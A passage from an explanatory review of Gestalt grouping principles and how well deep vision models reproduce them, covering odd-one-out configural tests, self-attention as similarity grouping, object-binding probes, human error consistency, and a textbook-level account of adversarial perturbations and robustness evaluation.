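# Gestalt grouping in deep vision models and its bearing on adversarial vulnerability

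## Gestalt principles, image classifiers and adversarial perturbations

Gestalt principles are rules that describe how people group parts of an image, treating them as one unit because of how they relate to each other. Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler, psychologists in Berlin, developed them in the early twentieth century, and the name comes from the German word for a form or structured whole. Image classifiers are programs, now nearly always deep neural networks, that take the pixels of a picture and output a label such as "leopard". They match people on many recognition tests. Yet someone can usually compute a tiny change to the pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes a classifier give a wrong label but that a person doesn't notice. People group parts of an image, and these perturbations mostly don't affect their judgement, which raises the question of whether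 the two facts are related.

### The principles

Wertheimer (1923), in *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms*, began with rows of dots. When the gaps alternate between 3 mm and 12 mm, people group the dots into pairs by *proximity*, and most cannot see the whole row in the opposite pairing. When the dots are equally spaced but change colour after every second dot, people again see pairs, this time by *similarity*. Wertheimer also set the two principles against each other and widened the gaps until similarity took over, so the relative strength of the principles was studied from the start. Later researchers measured these strengths. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) reviews experiments in which observers saw a lattice of dots for 300 milliseconds and reported which way the rows ran. Observers almost never grouped the dots along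 a direction whose spacing was more than about 1.5 times the shortest one.

*Good continuation* leads people to see an X with slightly curved strokes as two lines that cross, rather than two angles touching at their tips. If the free ends are joined so that each angle becomes an enclosed shape, people instead see two shapes that touch at a corner, which is what Wertheimer meant by *closure*. Research on neural networks mostly uses "closure" in a slightly different sense, to mean seeing a complete shape when only fragments of its outline are present, such as a triangle when only its three corners are drawn.

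*Common fate* requires movement. Wertheimer moved a few dots in a row upwards together, and when those dots came from different existing groups, they sometimes separated from their neighbours and formed a new group. Wagemans and colleagues give the less artificial example of a leopard in mottled foliage, which is hard to find until it moves and all its spots move together.

*Figure-ground assignment* determines which element has the shape and lies in front. Wagemans and colleagues distinguish it from grouping proper, which determines what the elements are. For example, a dark blob on a white page has a shape, while the page around it has none and seems to continue underneath. In Edgar Rubin's well-known drawing, the same border can belong to a vase or to two faces in profile, and what people see flips between them.

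Each of these principles holds only when other things are equal. They can conflict, and which one determines the grouping depends on the drawing. This may be why Wertheimer mostly preferred the word "factors", a preference Stemberger points out in *Wertheimer on Gestalt laws of Seeing and of Mental Health*, although "laws" became the usual term.

Wertheimer's 1923 paper does not include *coplanarity*, the grouping or comparing of regions that appear to lie in the same plane in depth. For example, a sheet of paper in a doorway between a dim room and a bright one looks white if it seems to hang in the dim near room, but dark grey if it seems to lie on the bright far wall. *Depth inversion with a 3D structure influences brightness perception* (Arai, Masuda and colleagues, 2019) reports that Koffka had already noted that coplanarity affects how light a surface looks. It also summarises Alan Gilchrist's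 experiments, in which a surface went from looking nearly white to nearly black when only its apparent position changed and the image in the eye stayed practically the same. Gilchrist's explanation was that people judge a surface mainly against others in its own plane. Coplanarity is hard to test on a classifier because a flat photograph gives only indirect cues to depth.

### Why these relations and not others

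When a branch hides part of the outline of a deer's back, the two visible pieces still lie on one smooth path. Edges of unrelated objects line up this way only by coincidence, and the alignment usually disappears if the viewer takes a small step to the side. So a visual system that joins aligned fragments will mostly be right.

*Disambiguating Multi–Modal Scene Representations Using Perceptual Grouping Constraints* recounts that Egon Brunswik and Joe Kamiya proposed in the 1950s that grouping reflects the statistics of natural images, and that several later studies confirmed it. The best quantitative evidence concerns proximity. Tadasu Oyama timed how long people saw a dot lattice as rows and how long as columns. The ratio of the two times fell with the 2.89th power of the ratio of the spacings, so doubling one spacing cut the ratio of times about sevenfold. James Elder and Richard Goldberg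 had people trace contours in photographs and measured the gaps between successive edge fragments. The frequency of gaps also fell as a power of their length, with an exponent of 2.92. Wagemans and colleagues find this convergence compelling. It is impressive, but the two quantities are so different in kind that there was little reason to expect such close agreement. The exponent also depends a good deal on what is counted. Another team, which did not restrict itself to neighbouring fragments of one contour, got 0.6.

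The principles also differ greatly in usefulness. In Elder and Goldberg's photographs, proximity removed roughly 75% of the uncertainty about whether two fragments belonged together, while good continuation and similarity removed about 10% each. Good continuation is useful where contours have gaps, a case that Geisler and Perry (2009) studied in *Contour Statistics in Natural Images*. They measured how pairs of edge fragments on natural contours relate in position, direction and contrast. They used these measurements to calculate how well an ideal observer could match fragments across an occluding object, and gave people the same task.

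### Learned or built in?

Wertheimer accepted that habit can group things. People read "314 cm" as a number and a unit, though nothing in the spacing of the marks makes them do so. But he did not think past experience could explain the other factors, and he had two good arguments. The first was against the claim that people find right angles natural because tables and windows are full of them. A table corner projects a right angle into the eye only when the table top squarely faces the viewer, which is rare. People do often perceive right angles, but that perception was what needed explaining. The second argument was a drawing of a W joined to an M. Most readers have seen both letters many thousands of times, yet they see a symmetrical pattern of curves instead of the letters.

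The second argument shows that good continuation and symmetry can override familiarity with two particular letters. Both principles could still depend on experience, because anyone who has seen many thousands of Ws has seen far more smooth contours. Image statistics do not settle whether the principles are learned or innate, since a child could learn a regularity that holds across all natural scenes, and evolution could also build it in.

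In the infant studies reviewed by Wagemans and colleagues, different grouping principles emerge at different ages. Newborns already group by similar lightness. Infants of three to four months group by proximity and good continuation, though by then they have had at least three months of visual experience. Grouping by similar form appears only at six or seven months, three-month-olds seem completely insensitive to closure, and contour grouping keeps improving into the late teens. Some grouping is therefore present at or near birth, and experience seems to shape at least part of the rest.

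### From pixels to a label

A neural network receives an image as a block of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A layer is one step of calculation that turns such a block into another, and a deep network chains many layers. The last layer gives a score for every possible label (1,000 in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs), and the network chooses the label with the highest score. Training determines the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in these calculations.

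In a *convolutional network*, a layer consists of small filters, often three pixels by three. Each filter slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies the pixels under it by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. Each later layer applies filters to the maps produced by the layer before it. Each number in a map is the output of one *unit*, and the unit's *receptive field* is the part of the original image that can affect it. With three-by-three filters, the receptive field is 3 pixels across in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. At this rate, a network would need 25 layers before any unit covered two contour fragments 50 pixels apart. Practical networks need fewer because they shrink the maps along the way, but the early layers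 of a plain convolutional network cannot link distant fragments, however they are trained.

Neuroscientists used the term "receptive field" first, and they use it a little differently. Many neurons in area V2 of the monkey's visual cortex respond more strongly to an edge inside a small receptive field when the figure lies on one particular side of the edge. Dresp-Langley, Grossberg and Reeves (2017) note in *Perceptual Grouping* that this preference depends on context far outside the field. In a network that only passes signals forward, a unit's receptive field is defined so that nothing outside it can affect the unit.

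A *vision transformer* works on fixed-size square patches, as Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) explain in *I Walk the Line*. A standard image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. In *self-attention*, every patch then receives a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on their contents. Each layer runs several of these mixing operations, called heads, in parallel. A patch on the left edge can therefore affect one on the right edge in the first layer. This makes long-range grouping easy to implement, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

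Grouping does not seem to need self-attention either. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports figure-ground behaviour in a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and similar behaviour in a convolutional network with the same kind of training. The comparison is brief and covers one principle, but it is a reason to look at training as well as architecture.

### What training rewards

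In *supervised* training, each image comes with a correct label, and the procedure adjusts the weights to raise that label's score. The model can use any regularity that predicts the label. If fur texture is enough to distinguish leopards from sofas, the objective doesn't require the model to use the animal's outline.

*Masked-image* training uses no labels. It hides a large part of each image, often three quarters of the patches, and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder fills in the missing ones. To get a classifier, developers usually discard the decoder and train a labelling layer on top of the encoder. *Contrastive image-text* training uses photographs with captions. One network encodes the picture and another encodes the text, and training makes the two encodings more similar when the picture and caption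 match and less similar when they don't. Such a model can classify a photograph by checking which of several short descriptions fits it best.

Of these objectives, masked-image training has the most obvious use for grouping, since continuing a contour is a good way to guess what a gap contains. It also lets researchers investigate the old dispute with an experiment that nobody could do with children. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of a pretrained masked-image network, one on 100,000 natural images and the other on scrambled versions of the same images. Scrambling kept much of the texture and colour but broke up the arrangement of the objects. They then had both copies fill in figures with parts missing.

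One of the figures was a cross with an arm hidden. The visible pixels are consistent with either a straight continuation of the nearby edge or a fourth arm matching the others. After training on natural images, the network's output was closer to the version with the fourth arm, with an average error of 0.073 against that completion and 0.269 against the straight edge. After training on scrambled images, it was closer to the straight edge, with an error of 0.007, compared with 0.247 for the fourth arm. On shapes with gaps in their sides, the network scored 0.52 after natural images and 0.26 after scrambled ones on a measure of how well the reconstructed boundaries matched the intended ones, where 1 is perfect.

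So training data can greatly change how a network completes a shape. The experiment does not show how the tendency first arises, because both copies began with it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. There was also only one training run per condition. When the researchers swapped encoders and decoders between the two copies, only the natural encoder with the natural decoder still favoured the fourth arm. This result is hard to interpret, because mismatched halves may simply work badly together, but it leaves open how much of the completion happens in the encoder, the half that a classifier keeps.

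### Adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image, usually too small for people to notice, that someone computes in order to make a classifier err. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from $y$. The attacker looks for the change

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

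and feeds the classifier $x+\delta^{*}$. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small; the attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to make it large. Why such small changes succeed is still a matter of dispute.

The condition under the arg max limits the size of the perturbation. In the most common version, $p=\infty$, it limits the largest change to any single colour value. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but networks usually receive it rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the limit is written as a fraction. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Each change is at most about 3% of the full range, but all 150,528 values may change at once, each in the direction that does the most harm.

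*Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated maximum size, and it means little without that size. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) uses limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, which are lower than usual, to show differences between models without driving every model's accuracy to zero. The smallest limit is less than one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked image in the usual format would round the perturbation away. An attack that small is a fair test of the network's computation but hardly a practical threat.

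**PGD**, projected gradient descent, is the basic tool. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. PGD moves all the values a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any that have crossed the limit, and repeats this many times, computing the gradient again for each new image. (The word "descent" is a misnomer, since PGD climbs the loss.) PGD is a *white-box* attack because the attacker needs access to the inside of the network.

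**AutoAttack** runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robustly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes its predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is *black-box*, meaning that it uses only the network's outputs. It changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. Hoak and colleagues call AutoAttack the de facto standard for measuring robustness.

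**Gradient masking** is the reason for including an attack that doesn't use gradients. If a network rounds its inputs or adds random noise, for example, its gradient becomes zero or useless. PGD then fails to find perturbations that would fool the network, and the measured robust accuracy is misleadingly high. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven models whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack would not run on them. They blame altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier reports overstated these models' robustness. The failed runs cannot confirm the overstatement, since they leave the true robustness unknown. Gradient masking still deserves particular attention in networks that imitate human vision, because their designs often include noise and unusual components.

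### Two questions

Researchers test whether a classifier groups the parts of an image by comparing its responses to images that differ in how their parts relate. One measure is the configural effect, the change in how well the network can tell two images apart when the same uninformative context is added to both.

Testing whether grouping changes how easily a perturbation fools a classifier requires an experiment that varies the grouping, keeps the rest of the network as similar as possible, and attacks the result with something stronger than PGD alone. Showing that a network groups is not enough. A network could link the fragments of every broken contour and still lose the right label to a change of 1/255, if the label depended mostly on texture or if the same change also broke the links.

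## Measuring grouping by proximity, alignment and similarity

### Four claims about grouping

When researchers write that a network groups the parts of an image, they may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is *sensitivity*, meaning that the network's activations (the numbers its units output) change when the same parts are rearranged. A stronger claim is that the network represents the parts as *one unit*, so that its activations encode which parts belong together. A still stronger claim, and the most important one for adversarial vulnerability, is *use*, meaning that the classifier relies on this unit when it chooses a label. Finally, a network may show a *human-like pattern*, succeeding and failing on the same images as people do.

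A single filter is enough to make a network's activations depend on proximity. Suppose a three-by-three filter has nine weights of 1, and the network subtracts 1 from each result and replaces negative numbers with 0. The input is a black image with two white dots, each one pixel in size with a brightness of 1. If the dots are neighbours, some position of the filter covers both, and the output there is 1. If they are 50 pixels apart, no position covers both, and the output is 0 everywhere. But a single dot with a brightness of 2 also produces a 1, so an output of 1 doesn't show that two things belong together. The difference in activations may not affect classification either, since both two-dot images get the same label if the later layers give this map a weight of zero. Nor does this sensitivity to proximity predict which photographs the network will get wrong.

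Early work often did not separate these claims. In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks through Gestalt Theory*, Amanatiadis, Kaburlasos and Kosmatopoulos (2018) tested six principles by altering images and measuring how far accuracy fell. For proximity, they turned handwritten digits into strings of dots and widened the spacing. A convolutional network trained on ordinary digits classified these well as long as the dots were less than 5 mm apart. For similarity, they changed the colour of the object in a photograph, which slightly reduced a second network's accuracy. They concluded that convolutional networks follow most of the perceptual mechanisms that the Gestalt principles define.

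The dotted digits are weak evidence for that. A filter a few pixels wide responds to closely spaced dots much as it does to a solid stroke, so a dotted 7 may reach the later layers as a slightly faint 7. The colour test is even weaker evidence, because grouping by similarity needs at least two items that resemble each other, and recolouring one object can only show whether the label depends on its colour. Amanatiadis and colleagues also did not test people on the tasks, so their thresholds cannot be compared with human performance.

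### Pomerantz's odd-one-out method

A better test, published by James Pomerantz and colleagues in 1977, isolates the relation between the parts. A participant sees four panels in a two-by-two grid, three of them identical and one odd, and presses a key for the position of the odd one as fast as possible. In one version, each panel contains only a diagonal line, which leans the other way in the odd panel. In the other, the same right-angled corner is added to all four panels, so that the line and corner form a triangle in some and an arrow in the rest. People find the odd panel much faster with the corner, even though it carries no information about which panel is odd and having more to look at should slow them down.

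Pomerantz's explanation is that the line and the corner together create an *emergent feature*, a property of their relation that neither has alone. A single line has a length, a position and an orientation, but it takes two lines to have an angle between them or to be parallel. The change in response time is the *configural effect*:

$$CE = RT_{\text{base}} - RT_{\text{composite}}$$

Here the base panels are the plain ones and the composite panels include the shared context. A positive value means the context helped, which Pomerantz took to indicate grouping. A negative value means the context interfered, as a randomly chosen one usually does.

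Because triangles and arrows are familiar shapes that differ in several ways at once, Pomerantz and Mary Portillo reduced the method to dots in 2011. The base pair is two images, each with one dot in a different place. Adding a second dot at the same place in both images can make the two dots close together in one image and far apart in the other (proximity), or make them line up at different angles (orientation). A third shared dot can complete a straight row in one image but not in the other (linearity, the simplest case of the alignment that good continuation depends on). Compared with the single dots, people were about 0.41 seconds faster with proximity, 0.36 seconds faster with linearity and 0.16 seconds faster with orientation.

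The method measures only how easily an observer tells two images apart, which is a bigger limitation for networks than for people. Most people would also report that the three dots form a row, so inferring grouping from their faster responses seems reasonable, but a network gives no such report. A positive configural effect in a network shows more than plain sensitivity, because the arrangement has to make the images *easier* to distinguish, but it doesn't establish that the network represents the dots as one unit.

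### From reaction times to activations

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Do DNNs trained on Natural Images acquire Gestalt Properties?*, applied this method to networks. Networks produce no reaction times, so Biscione and Bowers instead measured the distance between the activations of all units in a given layer for the two images in a pair. A larger distance stands for a quicker response. The network's configural effect is the distance with the shared context minus the distance without it, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

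An invented layer with four units shows how this works. Position P is close to position R, and position Q is far from it.

| Unit responds to | Dot at P | Dot at Q | Dots at P and R | Dots at Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dot at P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a dot at Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a dot at R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| two dots close together | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two single-dot images differ by 1 on two of the units, so the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them is √2, or 1.41. With the extra dot at R, the distance is √(1 + 1 + 0 + 4), or 2.45. Dividing the difference, 1.04, by the sum of the two distances gives a configural effect of +0.27. This division is one simple way to keep the result between −1 and 1. Without the fourth unit, both distances would be 1.41 and the effect would be zero. It should be zero in that case because each remaining unit responds to its own dot and nothing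 in the layer depends on how the dots relate.

In the third version of the preprint, Biscione and Bowers ran this test on 16 networks, including standard convolutional networks, networks designed to resemble the primate visual cortex, vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and one trained to predict the next frame of a video. They used 500 sets of dot images and 17 sets of line drawings and other shapes from Pomerantz's 1977 study. All the networks are old now, and the results are best read as showing what ordinary training on photographs produced at the time.

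In the output layer of the supervised convolutional networks, proximity and linearity had positive effects, as they do in people. In the middle layers the effects were negative, meaning the extra dots made the images harder to tell apart. On the 17 shape sets, the effects in the networks' output layer agreed moderately with those in people. Three of the sets that help people most also helped the majority of networks, but networks sometimes benefited from contexts that strongly hinder people.

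The location of the positive effects is the most informative part. Researchers generally think that people group early in visual processing, and that this grouping helps them pick out and recognise objects. Grouping in the output layer would come too late to help. That layer's activations are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so a positive effect there means that two nearby dots and two distant dots resemble different mixtures of household objects and animals. The arrangement does affect the classifier's output, but the effect doesn't have to come from any intermediate unit made of the two dots. Negative effects in the middle layers could come from max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. A context dot that falls near the dot that differs can then mask it.

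### Why two versions of the study disagree

In the second version of the preprint, Biscione and Bowers reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about the dots, describing the networks as insensitive to proximity, orientation and linearity. Proximity had a significant effect in some networks, but it was extremely small and appeared only in the last layer. Orientation and linearity had either no effect or a negative one.

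That analysis covered 8 networks and 100 dot sets, so one might suspect that the later sample simply revealed effects that the earlier one missed. The bigger change, though, was in the measure. The earlier versions used cosine similarity,

$$C(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|},$$

which compares the directions of two lists of activations and ignores their lengths. The configural effect was the similarity of the base pair minus the similarity of the composite pair. In an appendix to the third version, Biscione and Bowers reran the 16 networks this way. Proximity still had a positive effect in all of them, but the effect of orientation became negative in nearly every network, and linearity gave mixed results. Since the networks were the same, the choice of measure must account for that difference. Biscione and Bowers infer that the lengths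 of the lists carry part of the effect.

The invented layer suggests a further reason. Its two single-dot images have a cosine similarity of 0, because no unit responds to both. Adding the dot at R gives the two lists something in common, and the similarity rises to 0.29, which makes the configural effect −0.29. This negative value would indicate interference, even though the layer contains a unit that only detects proximity. Without that unit the effect would be −0.5, although no dot would then affect the response to any other. Cosine similarity therefore inherently tends to turn any shared context into a negative effect. Euclidean distance is the better choice for this purpose, and the third version's more favourable conclusion is the one to keep. The effects in the middle layers remain negative under Euclidean distance, so this tendency of cosine similarity can't account for them.

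In the earlier version, Biscione and Bowers also trained the networks directly to sort dot images by proximity, orientation or linearity. All but AlexNet, the oldest, reached about 99% accuracy on new images. The architectures can therefore encode these relations, and any weakness comes from what the networks learned by training on photographs. Biscione and Bowers found no link between the networks' grouping results and Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks match brain recordings and human behaviour in object recognition. That test was weak because the eight networks' scores ranged only from 0.41 to about 0.45.

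### Similarity and self-attention

With similarity, the argument starts from the design of the vision transformer. In self-attention, the network multiplies the list of numbers for patch $i$ by a matrix $W_q$ to get a "query", and the list for patch $j$ by another matrix $W_k$ to get a "key". The influence of patch $j$ on patch $i$ grows with the product of the two:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_q^{\top} W_k\, x_j$$

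This product is larger when the query and key match more closely. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that the calculation therefore groups patches by similarity. Each patch's representation moves towards those of the patches that match it, and matching patches become still more alike after a few layers. Mehrani and Tsotsos connect this with a scheme Steven Zucker described in 1978, which adjusts the interpretations of neighbouring points in an image until they are consistent.

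The argument is sound if $W_q^{\top} W_k$ acts roughly like the identity matrix, which leaves the patches unchanged. But training sets these weights, and nothing in the design guarantees that result. If the matrix were the negative of the identity, each patch would draw most on the patches least like it. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) decomposed the matrix in many trained transformers. They found that early layers attend more to similar patches and that late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones, especially in networks trained to classify. They interpret the early pattern as grouping and the late one as gathering context. Self-attention therefore seems to group by similarity mainly in the early layers, and as a result of training.

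Mehrani and Tsotsos also ran an experiment. They drew 1,800 images, each with four rows of small shapes that alternate between two groups. The groups differ in one respect: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. For every channel of a self-attention module's output (a channel is one map of numbers across the image), they averaged the activation over the shapes in each group and computed a grouping index,

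$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2},$$

which is 0 when both groups get the same average and 1 when only one group gets any. In a standard vision transformer, the mean index was above 0.2 in all layers and for all six features, and it exceeded 0.6 for hue in the first layer. They also divided the average for the groups by the average for the background. That ratio fell steeply from the first layers to the last, which they attribute to the network mixing shapes with background.

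The index doesn't measure grouping. If a channel responds to red, averaging 0.8 on red shapes and 0.2 on green ones, its index is 0.6, the same as if the image contained only one shape of each colour. A plain colour filter with no self-attention would score just as well. And because the index is an absolute value, it can't be negative, so a mean clearly above zero is weak evidence of grouping. Comparing the activations before and after self-attention, or showing each shape alone, would have been a useful control. The case for similarity grouping in transformers therefore rests on the formula and on the matrix analysis by Pan and colleagues.

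In a second experiment, Mehrani and Tsotsos used grids of 49 items in which one differed from the rest in colour, size or orientation. They averaged the output of the self-attention module over all channels and checked whether the peaks of the resulting map fell on the odd item. In most layers the map did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that self-attention does not do what human attention does, since such an item pops out to people. The result is also unexpected if self-attention groups the other 48 items, though averaging may explain it. If one channel is high on an odd red item and another is high on the green items around it, the average is flat. Mehrani and Tsotsos limit their claim about grouping to similarity and expect proximity and symmetry to be a problem for these models.

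### Do the patches become one unit?

If a network groups similar patches, it may also encode which patches belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. The probe takes the activations for two patches and predicts whether they lie on the same object. Always answering "different" would be 72.6% accurate. The probe's highest accuracy was 90.2%, on a transformer trained with DINO, a label-free method in which one copy of the network learns to match another copy's output for a different view of the same picture.

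A probe that compared two patches directly also did better than one that first assigned each patch to a class or object and then checked whether the assignments matched. The activations therefore seem to hold information about the pair, beyond what each patch depicts. This is closer to representing parts as one unit than anything in the dot experiments. Li, Salehi and colleagues also report that removing this information from the activations made the network worse at later tasks. That result only suggests that the network uses the information, because removing it may also have damaged other information in the same activations.

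Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, gave the same kind of task to 72 students. Each student saw a photograph with one dot in the centre and another some way off, and pressed a button to indicate whether both dots were on the same object. The researchers matched the distances for "same" and "different" trials so that students could not answer from distance alone. The students were right 90% of the time, and were quickest when the dots were close together on one object. For each network, a readout trained on about 30,000 similar dot pairs then answered the same question from the network's activations.

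The two studies agree on DINO but rank the other kinds of training in opposite orders:

| Training of the transformer | Li, Salehi and colleagues, best layer | Adeli and colleagues, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Supervised, with labels | 84.2% | 70.6% or 72.2% |
| Masked-image | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Always one answer | 72.6% | 50% |

The choice of layer is probably part of the explanation. Li, Salehi and colleagues found the strongest signal in the supervised network about 40% of the way through, and much of it may be gone by the last layer. The readouts and network sizes also differ. Whether a network appears to represent objects as units therefore depends partly on which layer is tested and how. The question is especially open for masked-image networks, since they do show proximity effects in a different kind of test, discussed later along with whether classification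 depends on arrangement.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, asked how the same-object signal depends on distance, and the result looks a lot like proximity. For two patches on the same large object, the probe's estimate that they belong together fell from 0.74 when they were less than 3 patches apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The curve was similar for smaller objects. An exponential decay down to a floor fits it well:

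$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

Singal warns that such a decay is roughly what to expect, because nearby patches look alike in any photograph. The floor $c$ is more interesting, since distant patches of an object stay linked more than nearness can explain. But the floor seems to depend on the kind of object. The probe's accuracy at separating patches from two different objects is about 13 points lower when both belong to the same class, such as two chairs, than when they belong to different classes. The gap is 5 or 6 points for a classifier that uses only the plain similarity of the activations.

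The decay also needs careful interpretation because Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs but did not match their distances, whereas Adeli and colleagues did. Same-object pairs are usually closer together, so a probe that can read a patch's position from its activations can improve its accuracy by using distance. Singal found the decay with three types of probe, but all three could have improved their accuracy this way.

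The dot experiments isolate a single relation, but leave it unclear whether the network groups the dots into a unit. Probes of patches in photographs give good evidence of a unit, but it is hard to tell which relation produced it, because patches on one object are close together, have similar colour and texture, and belong to the same kind of object.

### Do models make the same errors as people?

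Adeli and colleagues also trained a readout to predict how long people took to respond to each pair of dots. The DINO transformers did best again. Supervised transformers predicted these times better after further training to reproduce a DINO network's similarities between all pairs of patches. Few studies have changed a network's grouping structure and found that its match with people changed too. However, because the readout was trained on human response times, the result shows only that the information is available in the activations, and the network may never use it.

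Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared answers instead. They tested 45 models: 15 image encoders, 7 open models that take an image and reply in text, and 23 commercial ones, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. All the human data came from earlier studies. Three of the four tasks concern similarity:

- choosing the odd one out of three coloured swatches (120 trials);
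- counting the differently coloured sets of points in a scatterplot (40 trials);
- choosing the odd one out of three photographed objects (500 trials);
- naming the object in a black silhouette from 16 options (80 trials), which they use as a test of closure.

Their simplest measure is behavioural agreement, the share of trials on which the model's response $r_i$ matches the human response $h_i$:

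$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i \simeq h_i]$$

For silhouettes, $h_i$ is the most common answer among ten people, even when it is wrong. If their most common answer for a bear is "dog", a model gets credit for answering "dog".

*Error consistency* is agreement between two observers on which items they get wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The correction is necessary because two observers who are both right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of items even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Write $m_i = 1$ if the model is right on item $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and $p_i$ for the share of the ten people who are right. The actual agreement $A$ is the average of $m_i p_i + (1-m_i)(1-p_i)$ over all the items. If the errors were unrelated, the agreement would be $E = \bar{m}\bar{p} + (1-\bar{m})(1-\bar{p})$, where the bars denote averages.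 Error consistency is the part of the possible agreement above $E$ that the two observers reach:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 named 77.5% of the silhouettes correctly and people named 71.9%. With unrelated errors, they would agree about 62% of the time on whether an item comes out right. The actual figure works out at about 84%, which makes $\kappa$ 0.59. For SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, the figures are about 65% and 78%, and $\kappa$ is only 0.37 although it is more accurate. (The measure looks only at right and wrong. If a model calls the bear a truck and people call it a dog, that still counts as agreement, which is one reason to report $B$ too.)

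| Observer | Silhouette accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 (average pair) |
| MAE (masked-image encoder) | 0.388 | 0.188 |
| ResNet-50 (supervised, convolutional) | 0.738 | 0.315 |
| CLIP (image-text encoder) | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP (image-text encoder) | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four reached the error consistency of an average pair of people: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. The exact count deserves little weight because GPT-5.4-Pro exceeded that level by 0.004 on fewer than 80 images, and the consistency of individual pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. It is more certain that accuracy and error consistency were only loosely related across the models (a rank correlation of 0.38), so one can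 infer little from a model's accuracy on silhouettes about whether it finds the same ones hard as people do.

The models' rankings on similarity changed from task to task. In choosing the odd colour, GPT-5.4-Pro did best, matching people on 77% of trials, and DINOv2 was the best encoder, at 70%. Always picking the same position would score 35%. With objects, GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%, and CLIP was the best encoder, at 50%, while always picking the same position would score 39%. In the counting task, no family of models reproduced people's limit of somewhere between 6 and 12 colours.

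It is debatable how much of this is grouping. Choosing the odd colour out of three requires a sense of which colours are alike, as does grouping by similarity, but the swatches form no pattern and participants don't have to join any of them together. The scatterplots come closer to testing grouping, but a model could list the colours present without treating the red points as a set. None of the four tasks is comparable to Wertheimer's dots, where a change of colour makes people see pairs in an evenly spaced row.

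The silhouettes raise a similar doubt. Athreya and Malladi define closure as the completion of incomplete structures, but a filled silhouette has a complete outline. It lacks texture and internal detail, but nobody needs to fill those in to recognise the object. The task tests whether a model can recognise objects by their outlines, and the four consistent models evidently have trouble with the same outlines as people do. A test of closure has to remove parts of the outline. It also needs a comparison image in which the same fragments no longer suggest a common shape, because a model might otherwise recognise the object from one distinctive fragment, such as an elephant's trunk.

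## Closure, illusory contours and figure-ground assignment

The standard test of closure is a figure that the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa introduced in 1955. Three black disks, each missing a wedge, sit at the corners of an imaginary triangle. When the missing wedges face inwards, people see a white triangle lying on top of three complete disks. They see *illusory contours*, edges that cross the blank paper between the disks, and the triangle looks brighter than the paper around it. Rotating the disks so that the wedges no longer line up makes the triangle disappear. The rotated version has the same parts, so it can serve as the comparison image.

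### Familiar fragments and hidden objects

A network can name an object from one distinctive fragment, without closure. The Kanizsa triangle avoids this problem because no single disk suggests a triangle.

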